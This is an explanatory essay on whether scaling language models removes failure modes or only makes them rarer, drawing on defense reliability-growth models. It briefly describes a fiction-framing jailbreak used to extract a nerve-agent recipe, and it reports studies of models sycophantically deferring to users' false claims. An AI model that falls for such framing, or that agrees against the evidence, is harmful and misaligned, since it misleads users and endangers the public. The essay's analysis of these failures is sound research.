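# Does scaling AI models remove kinds of failure or only make them rarer?

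## Failure rates, failure classes and what counts as scale

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), more training data and more computation. Larger models usually fail less often, but they still invent facts, agree with users who are wrong and occasionally give instructions they should have refused to give. A falling failure rate therefore does not show whether scaling removes any kind of failure or only makes failures rarer.

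The difference between removing a kind of failure and making it rarer matters most at high volume. If a failure affects one answer in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day will produce a thousand failures daily. Reliability engineering, the discipline that estimates how often a product will fail in use, has terms for this problem, and most of them also apply to language models.

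### Failures, rates and modes

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a software failure as an occasion when a program's outputs do not conform to its requirements. The defect in the code that causes the failure is called a fault. Whether an output counts as a failure therefore depends on the requirements. A correct answer that arrives late is a failure if the requirement sets a time limit. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" fails a requirement to answer correctly but meets a requirement to state nothing false. For an AI system, then, a failure is an output or action that does not meet a stated requirement under stated conditions of use.

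The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the unit has to fit the service: one image for a classifier, a mile or an hour for a self-driving car, perhaps a whole billing dispute over several messages for a customer-support chatbot. If the rate is constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures, so a program that fails 0.1 times per hour runs for an average of ten hours between failures.

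A failure mode is a single mechanism that produces failures at its own rate. In ordinary software, it corresponds to a fault that a programmer can locate and fix. Researchers can seldom locate a language model's failure modes this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, so they mostly infer the modes from patterns in the failures. A failure class is a group of modes that lead to the same kind of result, such as false statements. If two modes rarely affect the same answer, the class's failure rate is close to the sum of its modes' rates.

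None of these rates belongs to the model alone. They also depend on the operational profile, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define as a probability distribution over the inputs that a system meets in actual operation. If P(x) is the share of use that consists of input x, and F(x) is the chance that the system fails on x, then

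failure rate = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all inputs x.

In an evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If a user asked nine of the easier questions for every hard one, the model would fail about 13% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would fail about 41% of the time. Failure rates are therefore useful for comparing a small model with a large one only if both answer the same mix of questions.

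### Hallucination, sycophancy and jailbreaks

Most of the evidence on scale and failure concerns three classes of failure. One is hallucination, which is false content that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the standard example. Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of team member Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

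The label "hallucination" covers several mechanisms. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) separates errors about arbitrary facts, such as a birthday missing from the training data, from errors that a model makes because it represents a regular pattern badly, as in some counting tasks. A better model could learn the pattern in the counting task, but there is no pattern from which to work out the birthday.

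Sycophancy is agreement with the user against the evidence. For example, a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the user replies that they have taught geography for twenty years and it is Sydney, and the model then agrees. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call this factual sycophancy, meaning that the model moves toward a user's mistaken and unsupported belief, relative to the answer it would otherwise give. The comparison is essential because a model that never had the right answer may agree out of ignorance. For that reason, the sycophancy data in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) include only facts that a small test model judges correctly.

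Here too the class has parts. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, start from the model's preference for the true answer a over a false answer b under a neutral prompt,

S₀ = log P(a) − log P(b),

and then measure how far social pressure shifts that preference, a quantity they write as ΔS. The model flips to the false answer when the push toward it, −ΔS, exceeds S₀. Say a model gives the true answer seven times the probability of the false one. Pressure that shifts the odds by a factor of five leaves the truth ahead, while a factor of ten produces a flip. Now let a bigger model favour the truth seventy to one. The tenfold push no longer flips it, although it responds to pressure exactly as strongly as before, and a test that counts only flips would record an improvement without revealing which of the two quantities had changed.

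A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it should refuse. A model might decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, then supply the recipe as dialogue for a character in a thriller. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden output. This differs from an ordinary failure rate because attackers choose their inputs. Someone who finds a single prompt that works can send it as often as they like, so the average over a test set of attacks may be a poor measure of the damage that one remaining weakness allows. Reliability engineers normally treat deliberate attack as a security problem, with its own assumptions about who the attacker is and what they can do.

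### Three changes that go by the name of scale

People who say that scale has made models more reliable may mean any of three changes. The first is scale in the strict sense, which means more parameters, training data and training compute. The second is a newer model generation, which may be larger, but whose developers have usually also changed the data and the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers, declines and follows instructions. The third is longer reasoning at run time, where a model works through more intermediate steps before it answers.

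OpenAI's published figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how far a new generation can lower a failure rate without any gain in knowledge.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, but its rate of false answers fell by about two thirds because it declined to guess on half the test. If declining to answer also counted as a failure, the failure rate would have risen from 76% to 78%. Abstaining doesn't require a large model. In OpenAI's example, a small model that can't understand Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that understands some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

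The same weights can have different failure rates depending on how the operator runs the model, because reasoning at run time can reduce errors without changing the parameters. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning".

To isolate the effect of size, researchers use a model ladder, which is a set of models from one family that differ mainly in size. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models with downloadable weights, from six families and between 0.3 billion and 32 billion parameters. In each family they could compare small models with large ones, and base models (which have had only the initial training on text) with versions the developer had further tuned to follow instructions. Vulnerability to pressure depended mainly on size. Tuning could make small models less robust, but it usually made large ones more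 robust. Comparing a small, lightly tuned model with a large, heavily tuned successor would therefore not show how much of the difference came from size and how much from tuning.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family also has weaknesses. Developers sometimes train the smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, so the models differ in more than size, and those in this study are much smaller than the largest in use. Comparing the tiers of a commercial product line is an even less reliable way to measure the effect of size. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 switched to an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, but the comparison did not hold data or post-training fixed, so the gap can't be attributed to size.

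### Why a count of faults is not a measure of reliability

Suppose that a ladder does isolate size and that the failure rate falls steadily along it. How many failure modes have gone? The rate alone cannot settle this, and the classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In 1984 Adams published a study of nine large IBM software products. As Zhao retells it, about a third of the observed faults belonged to a group that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. (Such faults come to light at all because many customers run the same program: 5,000 machines accumulate 5,000 years of use in one.)

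Zhao illustrates the consequence with his own arithmetic. Removing 100 of these 5,000-year faults prevents 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures per year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures per year, ten times as many.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used the same IBM finding to explain why software gets harder to improve as it gets better. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and removed early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take a long time to find, and fixing one brings little gain. In their data from the testing of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose a little under fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Their explanation assumes for simplicity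 that every fix works. The growth models used in US defense acquisition drop that assumption. They give each fix an effectiveness factor and use these factors to calculate a ceiling on achievable reliability, called the growth potential.

Modules in which testers find many faults can even turn out to have few in operation. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes two releases of a major commercial system in which almost all the faults found in testing before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. A likely reason is that testers had examined those modules thoroughly, though the study had no data on testing effort to confirm this. Similarly, the length of a list of jailbreak prompts or embarrassing chatbot answers depends partly on how hard people looked, and the list doesn't show how often an ordinary user will run into any item on it.

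The converse error is to infer from a falling failure rate that modes have been removed. For example, a hypothetical failure class might have three modes, which spoil 90, 9 and 1 of every 10,000 answers, or 100 in total. If a developer removes the most frequent mode, 10 failures remain. If a larger model instead makes every mode ten times rarer, the rates become 9, 0.9 and 0.1, and again 10 failures remain. The total falls by 90% either way, but in the second case the same inputs still trigger all three modes, only less often. Researchers have to measure each mode separately to distinguish the two cases.

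### What it means for a failure to be gone

A developer who says a failure is gone may mean that the system no longer has the mechanism that caused it. For example, an assistant without access to email cannot email the wrong person, however many tasks it performs. A correct argument about how the system works is enough to support this kind of claim, without test results.

The developer may also mean that the rate has dropped below an agreed limit. Zhao's hypothetical customer-support service is acceptable if its operators can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. A service at that limit would still mishandle 250 disputes in every 10,000. This is a good standard for many purposes, but anyone who uses it assumes that failures will continue.

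Or the developer may mean that testers looked for the failure and did not see it. Littlewood and Strigini showed that this is weak evidence by itself. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier grounds for confidence, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and of another 9,000, one in ten.

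Eliminating a failure mode here means only that its mechanism is gone and the failures it produced have therefore stopped. To eliminate a whole class, a developer has to do this for every mode in it, which is hard for a class as varied as hallucination or sycophancy. Removing a mechanism may also weaken useful behavior. When Shapira and colleagues zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models deferred to mistaken users much less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less ready to accept corrections from reliable sources.

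## How reliability growth models work in defense acquisition

Engineers rarely remove every failure mode from a new weapon. Some remain because a fix works only partly, others because a fix would cost too much, and others because engineers never see them. The US military still has to decide how much testing to pay for and whether a system is on course to meet its requirements, so its analysts built models of how the failure rate falls as engineers test and fix the system. The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), usually called MIL-HDBK-189C, describes the main models.

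The simplest reliability growth models describe only the total failure rate. Others treat each failure mode separately, so analysts can estimate how many of the remaining failures come from modes that engineers have already tried to fix.

### Test, analyze and fix

All the models describe the same routine. Engineers run a prototype until it fails, trace the failure to its root cause, change the design and test again. According to *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review the Pentagon commissioned from a National Research Council panel, engineers retest to check whether the change has removed the failure mode or at least made it rarer, and to find any new failure modes it has introduced.

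A repair is different from a fix. If a pump fails on a test vehicle and mechanics install an identical pump, the vehicle runs again but will fail just as often as before. A fix makes the failure less frequent by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate and maintain the vehicle.

Some programs install each fix as soon as it is ready, so the failure rate falls in small steps during the test. Others save the fixes for a break between test phases, so the failure rate stays level during each phase and drops in between. When engineers install a fix during a test, they can use the remaining hours to check whether it works, but they can't check a fix installed afterwards until the next phase.

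As in ordinary software, the first rounds of testing usually bring the largest gains, because the most frequent failure modes appear early. In 1,000 hours of testing, a mode that causes one failure every 100 hours is almost certain to appear. A mode that causes one failure every 10,000 hours has less than a 10% chance of appearing, and engineers can't fix a mode they haven't seen. Chance also affects the results, since two identical prototypes may reveal different rare modes in the same number of hours.

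### The Duane and Crow models

In 1964 Duane reported a pattern in the development testing of aircraft accessories. He divided the number of failures so far by the test hours so far, and plotted the result against test hours with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to the equation

C(t) = λt^(−α).

Here t is the total test time, C(t) is the cumulative failure rate and λ sets the scale. The growth rate α determines how quickly the failure rate falls, and an α of zero means no improvement.

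The cumulative rate includes failures from earlier, worse versions of the system, so it overstates the failure rate of the latest version. The total number of failures by time t is t × C(t), or λt^(1−α). The slope of that curve, (1 − α)λt^(−α), is the current failure rate. With an α of 0.34, for example, the current rate is 66% of the cumulative rate. As testing continues, both rates fall by the same proportion.

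Later records show that α is typically lower than the 0.5 Duane believed would suit almost any system. For systems whose use engineers measure in time or distance, the Department of Defense gives a historical mean of 0.34 and a range of 0.23 to 0.53. For missiles, the median is 0.47.

At the mean α of 0.34, ten times as much testing multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.34), which leaves about 46% of it. To cut the failure rate tenfold, a program needs 10^(1/0.34), or roughly 870, times as much testing. A program that has already tested for 100 hours would need some 87,000 hours in total, or about ten years of continuous running on one machine. The amount of testing needed for a tenfold cut is very sensitive to α, ranging from about 77 times as much at the top of the historical range to about 22,000 times at the bottom. The software testing data from Littlewood and Strigini correspond to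 an α slightly above one half.

Duane's line makes no allowance for chance. In 1974 Crow supplied a probabilistic version, in which failures follow a Poisson process. This means that the number of failures in one period of testing is independent of the number in any other, and that the chance of a failure in a very short interval is proportional to the interval's length. In the simplest Poisson process the rate of failures is constant, but in Crow's it changes with test time:

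ρ(t) = λβt^(β−1), where β = 1 − α.

The failure intensity ρ(t), the same slope as in Duane's model, is the expected number of failures per hour at time t. The system is improving if β is below 1, has a constant failure rate if β equals 1, and is getting worse if β is above 1. Engineers call this the power law model, or the Crow-AMSAA model after Crow and the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which popularized it. The National Research Council describes it as the industry standard in defense acquisition.

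In one of the handbook's examples, a subsystem failed 27 times in 900 hours of testing, an average of once every 33 hours. But the failures became less frequent, with 15 in the first 300 hours, 9 in the next 300 and 3 in the last 300. Fitting Crow's model to the failure times accounts for this trend and gives a β of about 0.72 and a current mean time between failures (MTBF) of 46.5 hours. Analysts can also calculate a confidence interval for that MTBF, which they couldn't do with Duane's line.

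The model has some odd features. At the very start of testing, its formula gives an infinite failure rate. It also has reliability improving smoothly during periods when nobody is changing the design. Planners deal with the infinite starting rate by assuming a constant average MTBF, M₁, over a first test phase of length t₁. After that phase, the planned MTBF is

M(t) = M₁ (t/t₁)^α / (1 − α).

The plan therefore depends heavily on t₁, the length of the first test phase. With an M₁ of 50 hours, an α of 0.34 and 10,000 total hours of testing, the formula gives a final MTBF of 166 hours if the first phase lasts 1,000 hours, and 363 hours if it lasts 100. The system and the engineering effort are the same in both cases. For this reason, the Department of Defense warns planners against making the first phase artificially short.

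Like any measure of the total failure rate, the power law also can't show whether individual failure modes have gone or only become rarer.

### Partial fixes and the growth potential

The models that treat failure modes separately first classify each mode by whether managers intend to correct it. An A-mode is one that the program will not correct, perhaps because it belongs to a component bought ready-made or inherited from an older system. A B-mode is one that the program will correct if testing reveals it. A mode can move from one group to the other if managers change their minds.

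The management strategy, or MS, is the fraction of the initial failure rate that comes from B-modes. An MS of 0.95 means A-modes cause 5% of the failures at the start of testing. The Department of Defense advises that the newly developed part of a system typically needs an MS of at least 0.90, and that planning on more than 0.96 is imprudent for most systems.

According to the handbook, a fix for a B-mode "will rarely totally eliminate the mode's failure rate". The fix effectiveness factor, or FEF, is the fraction by which a fix reduces that rate. If a mode causes ten failures in a given period, a fix with an FEF of 0.70 reduces that to three. In historical data that Ellner and Trapnell published in 1990, the average FEF for a system ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. The handbook adds that software fixes may have higher FEFs.

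These averages don't show how many modes the engineers eliminated. In a system with ten equally frequent B-modes, seven perfect fixes and three useless ones give an average FEF of 0.70, and so do ten fixes that each make a mode 70% rarer.

From MS and FEF, engineers can calculate the growth potential, which is the best reliability the program could reach if it found every B-mode and fixed each one with the given effectiveness. A system with an initial MTBF of M_I has an initial failure rate of 1/M_I. The A-modes contribute (1 − MS)/M_I of this, and nobody touches them. The B-modes contribute MS/M_I, and the fixes leave a fraction (1 − FEF) of that. The final failure rate is therefore

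(1 − MS)/M_I + (1 − FEF) × MS/M_I = (1 − MS × FEF)/M_I.

Inverting this gives the MTBF at the growth potential:

M_GP = M_I / (1 − MS × FEF).

With an initial MTBF of 100 hours, an MS of 0.95 and an FEF of 0.70, the ceiling is 100/0.335, or about 299 hours. If the FEF rises to 0.85, the ceiling rises to about 519 hours. The table gives the ceiling in hours for other combinations of MS and FEF, all starting from 100 hours.

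| FEF | Ceiling if MS = 0.90 | Ceiling if MS = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 198 | 209 |
| 0.70 | 270 | 299 |
| 0.85 | 426 | 519 |
| 1.00 (perfect fixes) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If every fix were perfect, raising the MS from 0.90 to 0.95 would double the ceiling. At an FEF of 0.70, the same change raises it by only about 10%, because partly fixed modes account for most of the remaining failures. In the 299-hour case, the system starts with 10 failures per 1,000 hours, of which A-modes cause 0.5 and B-modes cause 9.5. After engineers make all their planned fixes, A-modes still cause 0.5 and B-modes cause 2.85, so about 85% of the remaining failures come from modes that engineers have already worked on.

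The power law sets no upper limit on MTBF, so its forecast keeps rising for as long as testing continues. Suppose a system has an MTBF of 100 hours throughout the first test phase and then follows the planning curve with an α of 0.34. Once total testing reaches about seven times the length of that phase, the curve passes the system's growth potential of 299 hours, which is the most the program can achieve. An α that looks modest by historical standards can therefore produce an unattainable forecast. As a safeguard, the Army Evaluation Center recommends setting the reliability goal at 60% to 80% of the growth potential, or about 180 to 240 hours in this example.

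Past programs achieved roughly the gains that the ceiling formula suggests. According to the same handbook, the ratio of initial to mature MTBF averaged 0.30, so the failure rate typically fell by about 70% during development. Ratios ranged from 0.15 to 0.47, so even the largest reduction in failure rate was 85%, less than a tenfold cut.

In 2011 the Army adopted a planning model of this kind, called PM2, as the standard method for its largest programs. These models assume that a system has many failure modes, each with its own constant failure rate until someone fixes it. For a system that runs continuously, analysts assume that these rates follow a gamma distribution, which allows for a few frequent modes and many rare ones. The total failure rate drops each time engineers fix a mode, but the A-modes and imperfect fixes limit how far it can fall.

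### Projecting the effect of the latest fixes

The growth potential describes a program that has found every B-mode. Real programs stop testing long before that, and their managers want to know what the failure rate will be once engineers have installed fixes for the modes found so far. Analysts used to estimate this rate by discounting failures. If a mode had caused four failures in a test and engineers judged their fix to be 75% effective, the analysts counted one failure instead of four. They then divided the discounted total by the test time.

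This method overestimates reliability because it neglects the modes that have not yet appeared. Crow proposed a projection model that allows for them, which Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, dates to 1982. Its formula is

projected failure rate = λ_A + Σ (1 − d_i) λ_i + μ_d h(T).

In this formula, λ_A is the combined failure rate of the A-modes, λ_i is the initial failure rate of B-mode i, and d_i is the FEF of its fix. The sum covers every B-mode in the system, including those testers have not seen. The average FEF is μ_d, T is the length of the test, and h(T) is the rate at which new B-modes are still appearing when the test ends.

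That rate is also the combined failure rate of all the unseen B-modes, because a new mode appears whenever one of them causes its first failure. The formula's middle sum reduces the rate of every B-mode as if engineers had fixed it. They can't have fixed the unseen ones, so the last term cancels the reduction for them.

Simple discounting uses only failures that happened, yet it also gives unseen modes credit for a fix. The number of B-mode failures in a test estimates the combined rate of all the B-modes, including those that did not appear. On average, the modes that did appear failed more often during the test than their true rates would predict, and this excess makes up for the absent ones. Discounting the whole count therefore discounts the unseen modes as well.

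To estimate h(T), analysts look only at the time when each B-mode first appeared. If m different modes first appeared at times t_1 to t_m, they calculate

b = m / Σ ln(T/t_i) and h(T) = m × b / T.

Here b has the same role for first appearances of failure modes that β has for failures in general. A low b means that most modes appeared early and new ones have become rare.

The Department of Defense illustrates the method with a simulated system that has 100 B-modes. In 400 hours of testing, the system failed 42 times, or once every 9.5 hours. A-modes caused 10 of these failures, and 16 different B-modes caused the other 32. The assumed fixes for the 16 modes had FEFs between 0.46 and 0.92, averaging 0.72.

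Simple discounting reduces the 32 B-mode failures to 7.82. The failure rate is then (10 + 7.82)/400, or 0.0446 per hour, which gives an MTBF of 22.45 hours. This equals the system's estimated growth potential. Ignoring the unseen modes therefore means assuming that engineers have found and fixed all 100 B-modes, when 84 of them have yet to appear.

The times of first appearance give a b of 0.797, so h(400) is 16 × 0.797/400, or 0.0319 failures per hour. Multiplying this by the average FEF gives 0.0230, which brings the total failure rate to 0.0675 and the MTBF to 14.81 hours. The fixes still raise the MTBF by more than half, but by much less than the estimate from discounting.

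| Source | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A-modes | 25.0 | 37% |
| The 16 B-modes that engineers have fixed | 10.7 | 16% |
| The 84 B-modes that have not appeared | 31.9 | 47% |

Nearly half of the remaining failures would come from modes that nobody has seen. Each of these modes is rare, causing on average one failure in about 2,600 hours, but there are many. Another 400 hours of testing would reveal only some of them.

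The projection assumes that failure modes occur independently, that each occurrence makes the system fail, and that fixes don't create new modes. The fix effectiveness factors (FEFs) often come from the judgment of engineers, who may be too confident in their own fixes, instead of from tests. The only sure way to find out how well the fixes work, or whether they have caused new problems, is to test the system again.

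Hall adapted this approach to missiles and other systems that either work or fail on a single use. He replaced the failure rate per hour with a probability of failure per trial. His method also estimates the chance that testers will discover a new failure mode, and how much of a system's unreliability comes from known modes recurring.

### How defense programs fared

Many weapons programs have fallen short of their required reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the Pentagon's operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a nearly finished system under realistic conditions. The National Research Council reports that 30% of the 170 systems under DOT&E oversight since 1985 had not demonstrated their reliability requirements. In a separate review in fiscal year 2011, 9 of 15 systems fell short. Of the 52 major systems on which DOT&E reported to Congress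 between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production.

For the most expensive class of programs, the share of operational tests that met reliability requirements fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000. These figures imply higher failure rates than the 30% for systems since 1985, perhaps because they are based on tests rather than systems. The exact failure rate is therefore uncertain, but shortfalls were common in all the counts.

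The shortfalls do not by themselves show that the growth models were wrong, because a program can also fall short when it lacks the engineers to find and fix failures. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told the panel that the department had lacked systems engineering expertise for years. He said the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms abolished sets of military standards and cut staff.

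Many systems also entered testing with very low reliability. They had trouble recovering because the ceiling in the growth potential formula is proportional to the initial MTBF. With an MS of 0.95 and an FEF of 0.70, a program can at best triple its initial MTBF, however long it tests. A program that needs 300 hours and starts at 50 has to redesign the system or find much better fixes.

The panel concluded that designing reliability in from the start is better than raising it later through long, expensive testing. According to the National Research Council, commercial companies had mostly succeeded with early design work, while the Pentagon had relied on system-level testing and mostly failed. Late corrections can be costly. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to address quality problems in the F-22A fighter and help it reach its baseline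 reliability.

Another cause was the difference between developmental tests, which engineers use to improve a system, and the operational tests that follow. Ellner told the panel that a substantial percentage of systems were much less reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing. Developmental tests usually follow a script and often leave out enemy countermeasures and typical operators and maintenance crews. When ordinary troops use the system, its operational profile changes, and failure modes appear that the earlier tests could not have triggered. Some programs therefore seemed to be making good progress until operational testing.

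### How far to trust the models

Growth models generally include design fixes as the only change between tests. The panel found that defense testing often violates this assumption. In one of its examples, engineers test a system at low temperatures and find and fix some failure modes. When they then test it at high temperatures, its reliability is lower, even though it has fewer failure modes than before. Reliability can also improve because a test is easier, rather than because of the fixes.

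New functions cause a similar problem. When developers add software modules one at a time, each addition may bring more failures than the latest fixes removed, so the failure rate rises even if every earlier fix worked. An analyst can't tell this apart from ineffective fixes by looking at a single curve of reliability against test time.

For these reasons, the National Research Council concluded that time on test is often a poor predictor of reliability. It assessed the models' three main uses separately. Before development, when little is known about a system, it considered the models reasonable for budgeting test hours, provided that the assumed growth rates are plausible for similar systems. During development, it accepted their use to track current reliability if analysts check the assumptions. But it doubted that they would do clearly better than ordinary regression when analysts use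 them only to fit a curve.

The panel did not support using the models to forecast reliability without a comprehensive validation. It also expected that such a validation would regularly show that they cannot predict reliability "past the very near future". This holds even for a model that fits past data well, because extrapolating is harder than describing existing results.

The panel thought the growth potential could serve as a warning, because a value below the requirement indicates that a program has little chance of success without a major redesign. A value above the requirement gives much less assurance, because the program may never find all its B-modes and the estimated FEFs may be too high.

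The Pentagon has kept growth curves in its guidance since the review. The Department of War's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025), an extensive revision of guidance from 2018, still calls for a reliability growth planning curve in a program's engineering and test plans. It also calls for programs to assess during development how likely the system is to meet its reliability threshold in the initial operational test.

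Planners now try to allow for the drop in reliability between developmental and operational testing. The sample curve in DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance* steps down between the two, and the operational goal is still higher than the requirement. A typical plan reproduced by the National Research Council aims for a mean time between failures of 90 hours by the end of developmental testing and assumes a 10% fall to 81 hours in operational testing. The requirement is 65 hours. The margin leaves room for failure modes that only operational use reveals and improves the odds of passing a demonstration test.

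Hardware engineers often rank a system's possible failure modes by severity and probability. The Department of War advises against using this method for software, warning that it tends to produce arbitrary probabilities. The department instead recommends thorough specifications, fault-tolerant designs and testing, including tests that push critical software beyond its planned capacity until it fails.

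## Treating model scale as a fix in a reliability growth model

In a weapons program, engineers watch a system fail, find the cause and change the design. A larger language model will usually fail less often than a smaller one even if nobody has studied the smaller model's failures. A reliability growth model can still treat scale as an untargeted fix that acts on every failure mode at once, with a different effectiveness for each. The total failure rate can then drop a long way without any mode disappearing.

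### Matching the terms

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the standard methods of reliability engineering to AI. In their version of reliability growth, retraining a model, revising its policy and tightening a gate (an automatic check that can block an action) all count as fixes. Depending on the system, they measure use in miles, hours of work or calls to outside tools. Time is often a poor measure of use for AI. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that a chatbot's errors have no natural link to hours of operation, so they prefer an error rate per task.

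The other terms carry over with varying success.

| Term | Weapons program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Test hours or miles | Tasks, answers or tool calls |
| Configuration | One version of the design | One set of weights with its prompt, tools and settings |
| Repair | Installing an identical part | Running the same model again on the task it failed |
| Targeted fix | Redesigning the part that failed | Post-training against a known failure |
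| Untargeted fix | No close equivalent | Training a larger model |
| Failure mode | A cause that engineers can trace | A mechanism that researchers mostly infer from patterns of failure |

Any design change technically creates a new configuration, but the Department of Defense reserves the term for changes big enough to make the failure rate obviously different. Pan and colleagues are stricter about AI and want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or policy and retest whatever it affects, because the old test results may no longer apply.

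The handbook also warns about interim fixes, which improve a prototype during testing but differ from what will go into production. The production version then needs its own test. A developer who blocks a jailbreak with a filter or an extra line in the system prompt has made an interim fix, and the next model may need a different one.

Test time is the hardest term to match because, in a weapons test, it both exposes failures and leads to improvement, since engineers fix the failures they see. That is why Duane could plot the failure rate against hours. For language models, training compute belongs on the horizontal axis because it improves the model, but using a hundred times more of it exposes no failures. Testers still have to run each model on enough tasks to measure its failure rate.

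A new model release resembles the break between two test phases, when engineers install all their delayed fixes together. The failure rate changes abruptly, and the overall rate doesn't show which change was responsible. The effect of scale is easier to isolate in a model ladder, a series of models that differ mainly in scale.

On a ladder of models of increasing scale, scaling up has a separate fix effectiveness factor (FEF) for each failure mode. If mode i causes failures at a rate that falls as S^(−a_i), where S is scale relative to the smallest model and a_i is the mode's scaling exponent, multiplying scale by k removes a fraction 1 − k^(−a_i) of that mode's failures. This fraction is the FEF. For a tenfold increase, an exponent of 0.5 gives an FEF of 0.68, an exponent of 0.2 gives 0.37, and an exponent of zero gives no improvement. The next tenfold increase removes the same fraction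 of the remaining failures.

Under this equation, no finite scale gives an FEF of 1, so scaling never eliminates a failure mode. This follows from the choice of a power law, not from evidence about language models. A real failure mechanism might disappear entirely once a model is large enough.

### Three modes with different exponents

The total failure rate is then roughly the sum of the modes' rates:

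F(S) = Σ f_i S^(−a_i),

where f_i is the rate of mode i in the smallest model. Consider an invented system with three modes. They cause 60, 30 and 10 failures per 1,000 tasks, and they fall as S^(−0.5), as S^(−0.2) and not at all.

| Scale | Mode falling as S^(−0.5) | Mode falling as S^(−0.2) | Flat mode | Total | Flat mode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10 | 100.0 | 10% |
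| 10 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 10 | 47.9 | 21% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 10 | 27.9 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 19.4 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 10 | 15.4 | 65% |

At 10,000 times the original scale, total failures have fallen by 85%, but all three failure modes remain. The mode that caused most failures at the start now causes 4% of them, and the one that caused the fewest now causes nearly two thirds.

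An analyst who had measured only the three smallest models would probably expect far fewer failures at a scale of 10,000 than actually occur. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the best-fitting straight line comes within 7% of each model's total. If the testers had given each model 1,000 tasks, chance alone would typically move the middle total of 48 by about 7 failures, or 14%, so the line would look like a good fit. Extended to that scale, the line predicts 7.6 failures per 1,000 tasks, half the true figure.

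On logarithmic scales, each mode is a straight line, but the total is a curve whose slope at any point is the average of the modes' exponents, weighted by their current shares of the failures. The slope starts at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.36. By a scale of 10,000 it has dropped to 0.08, because the modes that respond well to scale now make up much less of the total. As long as the exponents stay fixed and differ from one another, the curve keeps flattening, so a line through two early totals will always predict too few failures for larger models.

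Even with only one failure mode, a forecast is as sensitive to the exponent as it was to Duane's growth rate. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 4 × 10^12 miles to reach a target fatality rate if the exponent were 0.5, and about 10^21 miles if it were 0.3. Perrone chose the inputs for illustration, so neither distance is a forecast.

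The gains also diminish for a different reason than they do in ordinary testing, where engineers tend to find the most frequent failures first. Scaling reduces whichever modes respond to it, however common they are. If the flat mode in the example had caused 60 failures and the fastest-falling mode 10, the same increase in scale would have cut the total by only 35%.

Targeted fixes become more valuable as the model grows. Suppose post-training against the flat mode had an FEF of 0.70, the historical mean for weapons. In the smallest model, it would remove 7 failures out of 100. In the largest, it would remove 7 out of 15.4 and cut the total by 46%, whereas a further hundredfold increase in scale would cut it by only 22%. But the developer would first have to know that the flat mode existed, which can't be seen in the total failure rate until late. Weapons programs deal with this by keeping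 separate records for each mode, and DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0* calls for plans that track failures by mode throughout the test program.

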